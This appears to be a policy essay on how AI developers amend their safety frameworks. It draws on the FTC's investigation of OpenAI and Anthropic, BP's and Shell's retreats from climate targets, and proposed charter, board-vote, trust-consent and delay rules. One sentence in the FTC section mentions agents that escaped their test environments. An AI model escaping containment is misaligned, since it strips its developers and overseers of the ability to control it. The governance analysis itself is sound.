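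On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Ruberry (2026) noted in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* that the news came a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House.

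ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that the FTC was looking into alleged unfair or deceptive acts. The FTC later subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, citing an unnamed source who spoke to Axios, reported that the agency wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, some marketing materials, and content about the companies' privacy policies. The source also expected the agency to seek testimony from their top executives.

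None of these accounts mentions changes to safety frameworks, so it isn't known whether the investigation covers them. It plausibly could, because documents about safeguards might include drafts of an amendment and the reasons for it, and marketing materials would help show what customers had heard about the old rules. But the investigation may be mainly about agents that escaped their test environments, which would raise the question of whether the companies followed their policies, not how they changed them. When the FTC confirmed the investigation, it did not say whether it had found any violations (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

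### Whether the FTC should bring a case

Supporters of an enforcement action could argue that a developer benefits from a safety promise as soon as it publishes one, because the promise may attract customers who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. If the developer can drop the promise once it becomes expensive to keep, it retains those customers without paying for what it promised. Honest competitors are then at a disadvantage, because customers can't tell which developers will keep their promises. The FTC already polices similar conduct for privacy, where it has acted over sums as small as $4,608 and before a company had used its new terms. It would be strange to require a company to ask before sharing a customer's address but let it secretly stop monitoring an agent that reads the customer's files.

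An FTC action could also be useful without a large fine. The FTC generally can't impose civil penalties for a first violation of Section 5. But once a company is under an order, each further violation may cost it up to $50,120, according to the FTC's 2023 figures, and the penalties can add up quickly for a company with millions of users.

The most serious objection is that developers would respond by promising less. SB 53 largely lets them decide how specific their frameworks are. A lawyer who had read an FTC complaint about a broken safety promise would probably advise replacing "will" with "expects to" throughout the next version. Legal action against a company that had openly explained its change would give developers a particularly bad incentive, because the company would have been safer making a vague, unenforceable promise from the start.

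The FTC also has less experience with catastrophic risks from AI than with privacy and advertising. It could end up defending an outdated safeguard because a company once promised it. A court might well reject the claim, given how far it would stretch a doctrine that, in these cases, rests on settlements.

These objections are much stronger against a case about version 3.0 than against one about the accounting firm. A developer that secretly weakens a safeguard its customers are paying for has harmed identifiable people, and the FTC could show that harm without judging how likely a catastrophe is. The same is true of a developer that keeps advertising a safeguard after removing it. A company could avoid both kinds of case by telling customers about the change beforehand and giving them a practical way to leave, so it would have little reason to stop making specific promises.

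## What happened to corporate net-zero pledges

Companies have made, revised and abandoned far more climate pledges than safety frameworks. Those pledges show what tends to happen when management can change a costly long-term promise on its own. The usual pledge is to reach net zero, which means cutting greenhouse gas emissions and removing or offsetting the rest. In *Corporate Net Zero Targets*, Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) counted 34 such commitments among 1,974 large companies in 2019 and 1,276 in 2024, or 65% of the sample.

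Most of these commitments are for about 2050, so nobody knows yet whether the companies will keep them. Earlier targets are better evidence because some have already come due, and others are close enough that meeting them requires heavy spending now.

### BP's production target

In August 2020 the oil company BP announced a plan to move away from oil and gas. Its chief executive at the time, Bernard Looney, wrote in BP's *Bernard's note to staff* that he expected production to be "around 40% lower by the end of the decade". BP has since changed that figure twice:

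| Announced | Planned 2030 production (barrels of oil equivalent a day) | Compared with 2019 | Shareholder vote on the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | About 1.5 million | About 40% lower | 88.53% in favor, May 2022 |
| February 2023 | About 2.0 million | About 25% lower | None |
| February 2025 | 2.3–2.5 million | About 4–12% lower | None |

The last comparison uses the 2019 output of 2.6 million barrels a day that S&P Global (2020) reported.

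In 2022, BP's shareholders voted on a report called "Net Zero - from ambition to action" (BP, *2022 AGM poll results*, 2022). BP's chair, Helge Lund, said the result gave the company "a clear mandate", according to S&P Global. Nine months later, BP (2023) raised the production figure and lowered its target for cutting emissions from burning the oil and gas it produced, from 35–40% by 2030 to 20–30%. BP said the pandemic and the war in Ukraine had made the world care more about secure and affordable energy.

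At the shareholders' meeting that April, Matt Crossman of the investment manager Rathbones asked why shareholders weren't voting on the new plan when 88% of them had approved the old one. Lund replied that "our strategy is not changing" and that investors had shown little interest in another vote, according to Net Zero Investor's *BP shareholders dismiss net zero push during messy AGM*. His claim that the strategy wasn't changing is hard to accept, because BP's February announcement had given the old and new figures side by side.

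In February 2025, 46 institutional investors wrote to BP's chair, Helge Lund, asking for a new climate vote, according to Argus' *Investor group urges BP to allow new climate vote* (2025). A week later BP dropped all the aims it had announced in August 2020 and said its production would grow. Lund said in BP's *Growing shareholder value* (2025) that the board had worked closely with management on the new strategy for a year. Net Zero Investor's *BP shareholders send clear message of disapproval to leadership* noted that the announcement came after the deadline for shareholder proposals, so investors could not put the question on the agenda themselves.

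Shareholders could still vote against Lund, who was already planning to leave. Argus' *BP defends pivot in face of investor discontent* (2025) reported that his support fell from 95.89% to 75.7%. He told the meeting that BP had consulted 75% of its institutional shareholder base and that a majority did not want a climate vote. Murray Auchincloss, the chief executive who had led the change in strategy, kept his seat with 97.3%. Many shareholders who objected to the lack of a vote were apparently content with the new strategy, or at least with Auchincloss. BP's current chief executive, Meg O'Neill, plans to update the strategy again in December 2026, according to Morningstar's *BP's New CEO to Outline Strategy as Balance Sheet Strengthens* (2026).

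### The reporting duties that BP could not drop

BP's board needs shareholder approval to change some of the company's climate commitments. In 2015 and 2019, shareholders passed resolutions that require BP to publish, among other things, how its investments and emissions targets fit with the Paris climate agreement. In April 2026 the board asked shareholders to revoke both resolutions, arguing that newer climate reporting laws had "largely superseded" them, according to ESG Today's *bp Shareholders Defeat Resolution Aimed at Reducing Climate Disclosures*.

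The board needed 75% of the vote and got 47.47%, according to BP's *Annual General Meeting (AGM) 2026 poll results* (2026), so the reporting duties remain in force. BP's production target from the same period is gone. The main procedural difference is that only the reporting duties were entrenched.

Another difference, though, is that publishing a report costs much less than leaving oil in the ground. Some shareholders were also angry that BP had refused to put a proposal from the climate group Follow This to a vote, so the defeat may have been partly a protest. The resolutions only require BP to disclose and explain its plans, so they didn't stop it from weakening its targets. A similar rule would require an AI developer to keep publishing risk reports but leave it free to raise its thresholds.

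### Shell's carbon-intensity targets

Shell asked its shareholders to approve a weaker plan, and they did. Its main targets were for net carbon intensity, the average emissions per unit of energy it sells. In March 2024, Shell changed its 2030 target from 20% below 2016 levels to 15–20% below, and dropped its 2035 target of 45% below. It kept its goal of net zero by 2050, as Fortune's *Shell waters down its 2030 carbon reduction target* (2024) reported.

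A company can reduce its carbon intensity without selling less oil. Suppose it sells 90 units of oil, each producing one tonne of emissions, and 10 units of clean electricity. The average is 0.9 tonnes per unit. If it sells another 20 units of clean electricity, the average falls about 17%, to 0.75 tonnes, although total emissions are the same. Shell said it now expected its electricity sales to grow more slowly than planned because it was putting "value over volume", according to S&P Global. Slower growth would make the old target harder to reach.

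The new range still includes the old figure of 20%, so Shell could say it might still meet its original target, but the range commits it only to the lower end. Shell gave no replacement figure for 2035, citing uncertainty about the pace of the energy transition. It did add a target for emissions from customers' use of its oil products.

Almost 89% of Shell's shareholders backed the original targets in 2021, according to World Oil's *Shell's updated energy transition strategy receives shareholder approval on reduced emissions targets*. They voted on the weaker strategy in May 2024, two months after Shell published it. ACCR, a shareholder campaign group, calculated that 26.7% voted against it or withheld their votes, compared with 23.4% the year before. The vote was advisory, so a defeat would have embarrassed the board but would not have forced it to restore the 2035 target.

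Shell's procedure was better than BP's because investors got to give an opinion on the actual change, but the outcome was much the same. Shareholders benefit if a company makes more money from oil, and many of the people climate change will harm own no Shell stock. A shareholder vote on an AI company's safety framework would have the same problem.

### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, launched in 2021 under a United Nations program, set common rules for banks that pledged to bring their lending and investments to net zero by 2050. It had nearly 150 members at its peak, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025).

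Members began leaving the alliance in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the US presidential election. Some US lawmakers also alleged that membership broke antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. The alliance tried to keep its remaining members by loosening its rules. Argus' *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025) reported that the alliance issued guidance in April 2025 that gave banks more flexibility. The alliance also stopped requiring every member to align its business with limiting global warming to 1.5°C.

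This did not save the alliance. In August it proposed replacing membership with voluntary guidance, and on October 3 its members, the same banks that the rules applied to, voted to do so. Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025) reports that it ceased operations immediately. Many of the banks that most disliked the rules had left by then, so even a requirement of unanimous consent would not have bound them.

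Each bank may still keep its own target, and the guidance remains available, but no alliance now sets minimum requirements for the targets. A similar group for asset managers suspended its work in January 2025 and consulted stakeholders for about half a year. Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025) reported that the group returned in October without asking members to commit to net zero by 2050.

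AI developers might hope that a joint agreement would reduce competitive pressure to weaken their frameworks. The banks' experience suggests that such an agreement is fragile if members can leave freely, and could attract antitrust complaints.

### What happened to companies that missed their targets

BP, Shell and the banking alliance all attracted plenty of press coverage. That is unusual, according to a study that *Nature Climate Change* published in January 2025. Its authors, Lu, Kim and Jiang, in *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, summarize what happened at 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020:

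| Outcome | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported meeting the target | 633 | 61% |
| Reported missing it | 88 | 8% |
| Disappeared: no published outcome found | 320 | 31% |

The airline Finnair is one of the companies that stopped mentioning their 2020 targets. In 2020, it left the target out of its financial statements and set new ones for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Some of these companies may have met their targets without saying so, but companies usually publicize their successes.

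The researchers found 2020 sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets. Only 26 of these companies acknowledged in their reports that they had fallen short, and only 16 did so in plain terms such as "missing" the target. None of the 88 issued a press release about it. The media covered three of the failures, all of which the companies had already admitted.

Successes got hardly more media coverage than failures, with 14 articles about the 633 companies that met their targets. But new targets were widely covered, and agencies that rate companies on environmental and social issues treated them as good news. A company could therefore get most of the publicity for a target on the day it was announced.

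Lu and colleagues found no significant change in share prices or trading volumes when companies failed to meet their targets, and no significant harm to those companies in media sentiment, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals. With only 88 failures, they could have missed a small effect. Investors also can't react to failures they never hear about, so the result doesn't show that they would ignore a well-publicized one.

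Investors might even welcome a company dropping its target. *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025), a separate study of 2,417 announcements, found that share prices tended to fall when a company announced a target. They fell further when the company's disclosures were more credible, and the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their emissions more. Investors seem to see a believable target as a cost. If so, dropping one is unlikely to hurt a company's share price.

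The Science Based Targets initiative, a nonprofit that checks whether companies' targets are consistent with climate science, also keeps a public list of companies that have committed to setting a target later. If a company misses the deadline for submitting its target, the initiative marks the commitment as removed. It has removed hundreds of commitments this way, including Microsoft's and Unilever's, though according to Entrepreneur there is little consequence beyond bad press. A removal shows that a company missed the submission deadline, not that its emissions rose. Still, a public list kept by an outside organization makes it much harder for a company to drop a promise unnoticed, and AI developers could use one too.

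### The case for revising a target openly

Companies that weaken their targets often say the originals were unrealistic. Auchincloss told BP's shareholders that the company had gone "too far too fast" and that its optimism about the energy transition was "misplaced". If a target can't be met, revising it early gives investors better information than keeping it until the deadline and then saying nothing. By that standard, BP and Shell did well, because they published their old and new figures years before 2030. Most of the companies that missed 2020 targets never plainly admitted it.

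But a company may call a target "unachievable" because it can't be met or because meeting it would hurt the business. An airline may need cleaner fuel that nobody yet makes in sufficient quantities. BP could have produced less oil whenever it chose, but it had no profitable way of doing so. By February 2025 it had cut the emissions from its own operations by about 38%, beating its target of 20% by 2025. It gave up the target that limited how much oil and gas it could sell. Anthropic could likewise have kept the promise to pause that it dropped, but it would have fallen behind competitors.

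Revising a target openly can also hide a failure from later readers. If BP produces 2.4 million barrels a day in 2030, someone who checks only its current target range will record a success, even though production will be about 60% above the figure its shareholders endorsed.

### How far the comparison holds

Climate pledges and safety frameworks are both voluntary promises that cost money and may put a company at a disadvantage against less careful rivals. In both cases, most of the people at risk are outside the company and have no vote.

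Climate targets are easier to measure than AI safety requirements. Anyone can compare BP's output in 2024, about 2.36 million barrels a day, with its plan for 2030. Deciding whether AI has doubled the pace of research takes much more judgment, so a developer has more room to miss a requirement without admitting it. Still, 320 companies' climate targets disappeared, although they were about quantities that companies can count. AI developers are probably less likely to drop a commitment unnoticed, because only about a dozen have frameworks and researchers compare the versions closely.

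The time horizons also differ. Looney set BP's production target ten years ahead, and BP is now on its third chief executive since then. An AI developer may reach a threshold within months of writing it, while the people who wrote it are still in charge. Those people would find it harder to blame predecessors for the rule, but they would have less time to prepare, and the pressure to change it may come when a model is nearly ready for release.

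The harm from a weaker climate target is mostly gradual. One company's extra emissions add a little to a global total, and governments can partly make up for them later with stricter policies. A single AI model without adequate safeguards might cause a catastrophe, and a developer can't recall a model once thieves have copied it. BP's investors had two years between its first and second retreats to argue for a different course, but there may be no such interval after an AI developer weakens a safeguard and releases a model.

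## Rules that would make amendments harder

An entrenched rule is harder to change than an ordinary decision of the body that adopted it. BP's climate reporting duties were entrenched, but its production target was not.

AI developers could entrench parts of their safety frameworks too, but they would have to put the protection somewhere that the people who amend the framework can't easily delete it. Suppose Anthropic's scaling policy said that five of seven directors must approve any amendment. Four directors could delete that sentence and then pass any amendment they liked, because under Delaware law a higher voting requirement binds directors only if it is in the company's charter or bylaws.

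### How hard each document is to change

A Delaware company keeps its rules in several documents, listed here from easiest to hardest to change:

| Document | Who can change it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Management plan | Whoever management puts in charge | Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap; OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, unless the Safety and Security Committee must approve changes |
| Board policy | A majority of directors at a valid meeting | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
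| Bylaws | Stockholders, and usually the board too | Rules for calling board meetings |
| Charter | The board and then the stockholders | OpenAI's rule that directors consider only the mission on safety issues |
| Charter provision with extra protection | The same, with a supermajority or a class vote | Anthropic's provisions on the Trust, as of 2024 |

A bylaw could require five votes to change a safety policy. Bylaws are less suited to setting the safeguards themselves, because the Delaware Supreme Court held in *CA v. AFSCME* (2008) that bylaws should govern how directors make decisions rather than what they decide.

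To amend the charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, the directors must first adopt a resolution that sets out the change and declares it advisable. The stockholders then vote. The change normally needs a majority of all the votes that could be cast, so not voting has the same effect as voting no.

The charter can also require a supermajority, such as two-thirds, and the company can then remove that requirement only by the same supermajority. Delaware law gives a class of stock a separate vote on any amendment that would harm its special rights, even if that class otherwise can't vote, as with Anthropic's Class N.

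If charter amendments at Anthropic count as general stockholder matters, on which the founders hold 50.1% of the votes, four directors and four founders could pass an ordinary amendment against the wishes of every other stockholder. If amendments required two-thirds of the votes, the founders would also need about a third of the remaining votes. At 75%, they would need about half. Their own ordinary shares would supply some of these.

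Anthropic has changed its charter before. Willison (2026) found that the 2021 version stated the company's purpose as "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that later versions use different wording. Startups often rewrite their charters when they raise money. By 2024, Anthropic had protected some provisions more strongly. According to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, changing either the section on the Trust or the article on amendments required a 75% board vote and a set level of stockholder support. A simple majority therefore couldn't remove the 75% requirement and then change the section on the Trust.

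Anthropic also plans to make its directors harder to replace. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have left and their special share is gone. This will slow down anyone who wants to change the safety policy by replacing the board, but the directors will still be able to change the policy themselves at their next meeting.

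### More votes on the board

One possible rule would require two-thirds of all directors to approve any amendment that weakens a safeguard. On a seven-member board, that means five votes instead of a majority of four. On a 12-member board, it means eight instead of seven, and a commenter in *For your consideration*, a discussion of proposed bylaws on a Python programming forum, called that difference hardly worth the effort.

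Requiring one extra vote matters much more when directors vote in blocs. The three Anthropic directors whom the Trust elects on its own can't stop an amendment that needs four votes, but they could stop one that needs five. The three directors whom other stockholders elect would gain the same power, which management could use to block improvements to a weak policy. The five-vote rule therefore shouldn't cover amendments that only strengthen safeguards.

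The rule should also count every seat. If it counted only the directors present, three votes would be enough at a meeting of four.

Williams and Freund suggest using the board differently, by requiring its approval before Anthropic deploys any model above a certain capability level. They think this would be a relatively small burden. Directors who had agreed to lower a safeguard in general would have to vote again on the first model deployed under the change, with its test results in front of them, though the policy itself would be no harder to amend.

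### Consent from a trust or an outside body

A developer could also require a second body to approve any amendment that weakens its safety policy. At Anthropic, the obvious candidate is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the board currently only has to consult. This rule is also a hypothetical example, though OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may already have a similar right under its contract with the company.

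If Anthropic wrote the Trust's right of consent into the scaling policy, the board could remove it. A contract would be more secure. The Trust is a stockholder, and since 2024 Delaware law has expressly allowed a company to promise a stockholder that it will get a particular person's approval before taking specified actions.

The most secure option would be to attach the consent right to the Trust's Class T share in the charter. The directors couldn't remove it without a stockholder vote, and the Trust would normally get a class vote too. Putting a safety rule elsewhere in the charter wouldn't give the trustees the same say, because the Class T share generally carries no vote on other matters.

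### Delays, freezes and fixed versions

Three more illustrative designs would let the board weaken the framework but stop it from applying the weaker text to a model awaiting release.

The first rule would impose a delay of, say, 90 days on changes that weaken safeguards, while changes that strengthen them would take effect at once. The US Constitution has a similar delay for laws that change congressional pay, which can't take effect until after the next House election, so members can't vote themselves an immediate raise. A 90-day delay would likewise keep a company from benefiting immediately when it lowers its own requirements.

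A testing freeze would block amendments from the developer's first dangerous-capability tests on a model until its release. If the freeze covered the whole framework, a busy developer could hardly ever amend it. Eight releases a year with six weeks of testing each would take 336 days if the tests didn't overlap. It makes more sense to freeze the rules only for the model being tested and let the board change them for others. A developer could still evade the freeze by running informal tests, seeing a worrying result and amending the framework before the official tests began.

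The company would have less chance to do this if the version in force when training began governed the model until its release. Many local governments similarly hold a building to the code in force when the builder applied for a permit. That usually protects builders from stricter rules, whereas the rule for safety frameworks would protect the public from weaker ones, so a developer could always choose to apply a stricter version. Under this rule, Anthropic couldn't have relied on its narrower promise about insiders for Claude Opus 4, which it released eight days after making the change.

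Developers often build a new model by training an old one further, so it can be hard to say when training starts. A company that wanted a weaker version of its policy to apply could call the next round of training a fresh start. Companies would also have to keep track of several versions at once. For example, models that Anthropic began training in January, March, early May and late July 2026 would have fallen under four different versions of its policy.

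A board can't make these rules fully binding on its successors by passing a resolution. In *Quickturn v. Shapiro* (1998), directors resisting a hostile takeover had adopted a rule that barred a newly elected board, for six months, from removing the company's takeover defense to sell to the bidder. The Delaware Supreme Court struck the rule down because only the charter could limit a future board's basic powers that way. A 90-day delay on amendments to a safety policy would therefore be mainly a public promise unless the charter or a law such as SB 53 backed it.

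### A core rule in the charter

Delaware law lets a charter restrict what the company and its directors may do. Courts can treat a board resolution that violates the charter as void, and a stockholder can ask a court to stop the violation. A charter restriction would be a much stronger protection than a promise in a board policy.

It is difficult to choose a rule that will still make sense in a few years. Anthropic adopted three different definitions of its automated-research threshold between February and July 2026. If the threshold had been in the charter, each correction would have needed a stockholder vote. OpenAI's charter rule about the mission is general enough to last, but it is hard to prove that directors have broken it.

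A procedural rule could be both durable and easy to check. For example, the charter could require a risk report every six months, or require votes from five directors and 90 days' notice before anyone could weaken the safety policy. The thresholds would stay in the policy, where the board could correct them, and the directors couldn't avoid the procedure by deleting it first. But like BP's reporting duties, such a rule wouldn't preserve any particular safeguard.

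### One amendment before a board of seven

Suppose a developer's framework requires outside experts to spend 20 days testing any model with advanced hacking abilities. On March 2, the board considers cutting this to five days. The company has such a model and plans to release it on April 1. The trustees oppose the change.

| Board vote | Four votes needed | Five votes needed | Four votes and the Trust's consent | Four votes and a 90-day delay |
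|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–3 | Takes effect March 2 | Fails | Blocked | Takes effect May 31 |
| 5–2 | Takes effect March 2 | Takes effect March 2 | Blocked | Takes effect May 31 |
| 7–0 | Takes effect March 2 | Takes effect March 2 | Blocked | Takes effect May 31 |

The five-vote rule makes a difference only when the board is closely divided. Management would need to persuade one more director, perhaps by offering 12 days of testing instead of five. If all the directors shared the same mistaken view, the rule would not stop them, but the trustees could still refuse their consent.

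The delay would protect the testing of this model, though it wouldn't stop the amendment. The company could still release the model on April 1 if the outside experts started by March 12. It could instead wait for the weaker rule to take effect, but it would then lose two months of sales to save 15 days of testing. The trustees would also have until May 31 to replace any of their directors who had voted for the change and to seek another vote.

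If the trustees supported the amendment, requiring their consent would have no effect at all. The delay would still apply.

### Karnofsky's case against rigid commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, made the most detailed argument against such rules in his personal post *responsible scaling policy v3*. He calls rigid commitments a "double-edged sword" because they make it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if it predicted the future well, but harder to do the right thing if it predicted badly.

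Karnofsky's main example is protection against state-backed hackers. Many people understood version 2 to require this once models reached its higher thresholds, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the company's work so much that the effect would be similar.

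He also thought that pausing alone would probably backfire. He expected Anthropic to spend a long time in what he calls a "grey zone", unable to show that the risks were either low or high. If it paused then, he thought outsiders would find it alarmist and rivals would raise money and recruit staff more easily.

Karnofsky writes that it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, and that he would like some friction, though less than he encountered with version 3.0. He began pushing for that rewrite in February 2025, a year before Anthropic adopted it.

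Several commenters on *responsible scaling policy v3* disagreed. One wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In his view, a promise that a company can change whenever it likes isn't a commitment, and if Anthropic meant to keep its rules only while competitors adopted similar ones, it should have said so. Another objected to the phrase "living document". This commenter argued that readers had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards, but not to remove the rule that it would stop if it couldn't meet them, and that some had made career decisions because of that rule. A third pointed out that the people defending the change stood to gain a lot of money from Anthropic's success.

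Other critics had never believed the promise. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said he would have felt betrayed if he had ever had any faith in the policy.

Karnofsky replied that he had always expected major changes, because other projects he had worked on had ended up almost unrecognizable. He accepted that the complaints about reliance probably had some truth to them, but said he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what to whom. He also noted that his earlier writing had discussed escape clauses.

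Karnofsky's argument is persuasive against entrenching a very demanding result years in advance, but much less so against entrenching a procedure. With a 90-day delay, version 3.0 would have taken effect on May 25, 2026, instead of February 24. He considered the change urgent and would probably have disliked the wait, but it wouldn't have forced Anthropic to pause for years. The friction he describes also came from inside the company, where outsiders couldn't see it, and they can't count on the next person who wants an amendment to face as much.

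A voting rule can remove some of the reward for changing a policy for bad reasons, for example by keeping a weaker safeguard from applying to the model that prompted the change. It can't show whether directors' reasons are good or bad.

### Late corrections and weaker promises

Stricter procedures would delay some good amendments. Anthropic put a lot of work into limiting how fast data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal a large model. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that the focus on a few such measures drew effort away from more routine security. Suppose the framework required those limits and the security team wanted to relax them so it could fix weaknesses elsewhere. The amendment would remove a safeguard even if it made the company safer overall. A 90-day delay would force the team to maintain the limits in the meantime, and a company with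 eight releases a year would launch about two models in that period.

The framework could let a substitution take effect immediately if an outside reviewer found the new protection at least as strong. This would help more with security controls, which experts can compare reasonably well, than with biological risks. Anthropic says the laboratory studies it has supported take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Requiring firm evidence before every amendment could therefore block corrections indefinitely, whereas a fixed delay would eventually end.

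A company might also respond to strict amendment rules by promising less. Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had expected people to treat revisions as dishonorable. Anthropic says it could have defined its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

A weaker promise may be worth more if the company is more likely to keep it. For example, an ambitious safeguard might prevent 100 units of harm but have only a 20% chance of surviving until the company needs it, which gives it an expected value of 20 units. A modest safeguard that would prevent 40 units and has a 90% chance of surviving has an expected value of 36.

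This calculation leaves out the benefits an ambitious promise can bring before anyone tests it. Karnofsky credits the scaling policy with getting many departments to work together on protection against jailbreaks, mainly, he thinks, because everyone knew the company's leaders had publicly set the goal. A developer could keep that benefit by entrenching a few modest rules and leaving its more ambitious goals easy to revise. Anthropic has separated its goals from its commitments in roughly this way, but has not entrenched the commitments.

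### A veto holder who is wrong or captured

A body that can veto amendments could make a serious mistake. Karnofsky raises this concern about outside reviewers, who see confidential information and can publicly criticize Anthropic. He writes that Anthropic has "relatively little recourse" if their criticism is unreasonable, because it can't easily argue about private details in public. A body with a veto would have more power than these reviewers.

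If a veto holder wrongly refuses an amendment, the old text stays in place, so the harm depends on what that text requires. The company can tolerate five extra days of testing, but if the text requires an indefinite pause, the veto holder could decide the company's future.

One safeguard would require the veto holder to give written reasons within 14 days and allow six of seven directors to override the veto. At Anthropic, those six would have to include at least two of the three directors the Trust elects on its own. The trustees could replace those directors, though, so a determined Trust might defeat an override unless the board acted quickly.

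The opposite danger is capture, in which the reviewing body becomes too close to the company to judge its amendments independently. Karnofsky notes that many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best qualified to review the company. A nonprofit that hoped for their donations might hesitate to refuse an amendment. If it approved everything, the company would be as free to amend its policy as it is now, but the public would wrongly believe that an independent body had agreed. Publishing the body's reasons and funding sources would make capture easier to detect.

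### Telling loosening from tightening

A rule that applies only to changes that weaken safeguards depends on someone recognizing those changes. Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard shows how hard this can be. Some people thought the company meant to stop even sophisticated employees with authorized access from stealing a model, while others thought it had never intended to go that far. The first group therefore saw the narrower wording in version 2.2 as loosening the standard, while the second saw it as a more accurate description of the existing one.

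The old text supported the first group, since it included a promise to protect against most insider risk. A sensible default would be to compare the old and new wording and treat an amendment as weakening the policy unless every obligation is clearly at least as strict as before. This would delay some harmless clarifications. The company could limit the delays by splitting any amendment that strengthens some obligations and weakens others, so that the stronger parts took effect at once.

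The officers who propose an amendment shouldn't have the final say on how to classify it. If any two directors, or the Trust, could send it through the slower procedure, the officers would gain little by calling it a clarification.
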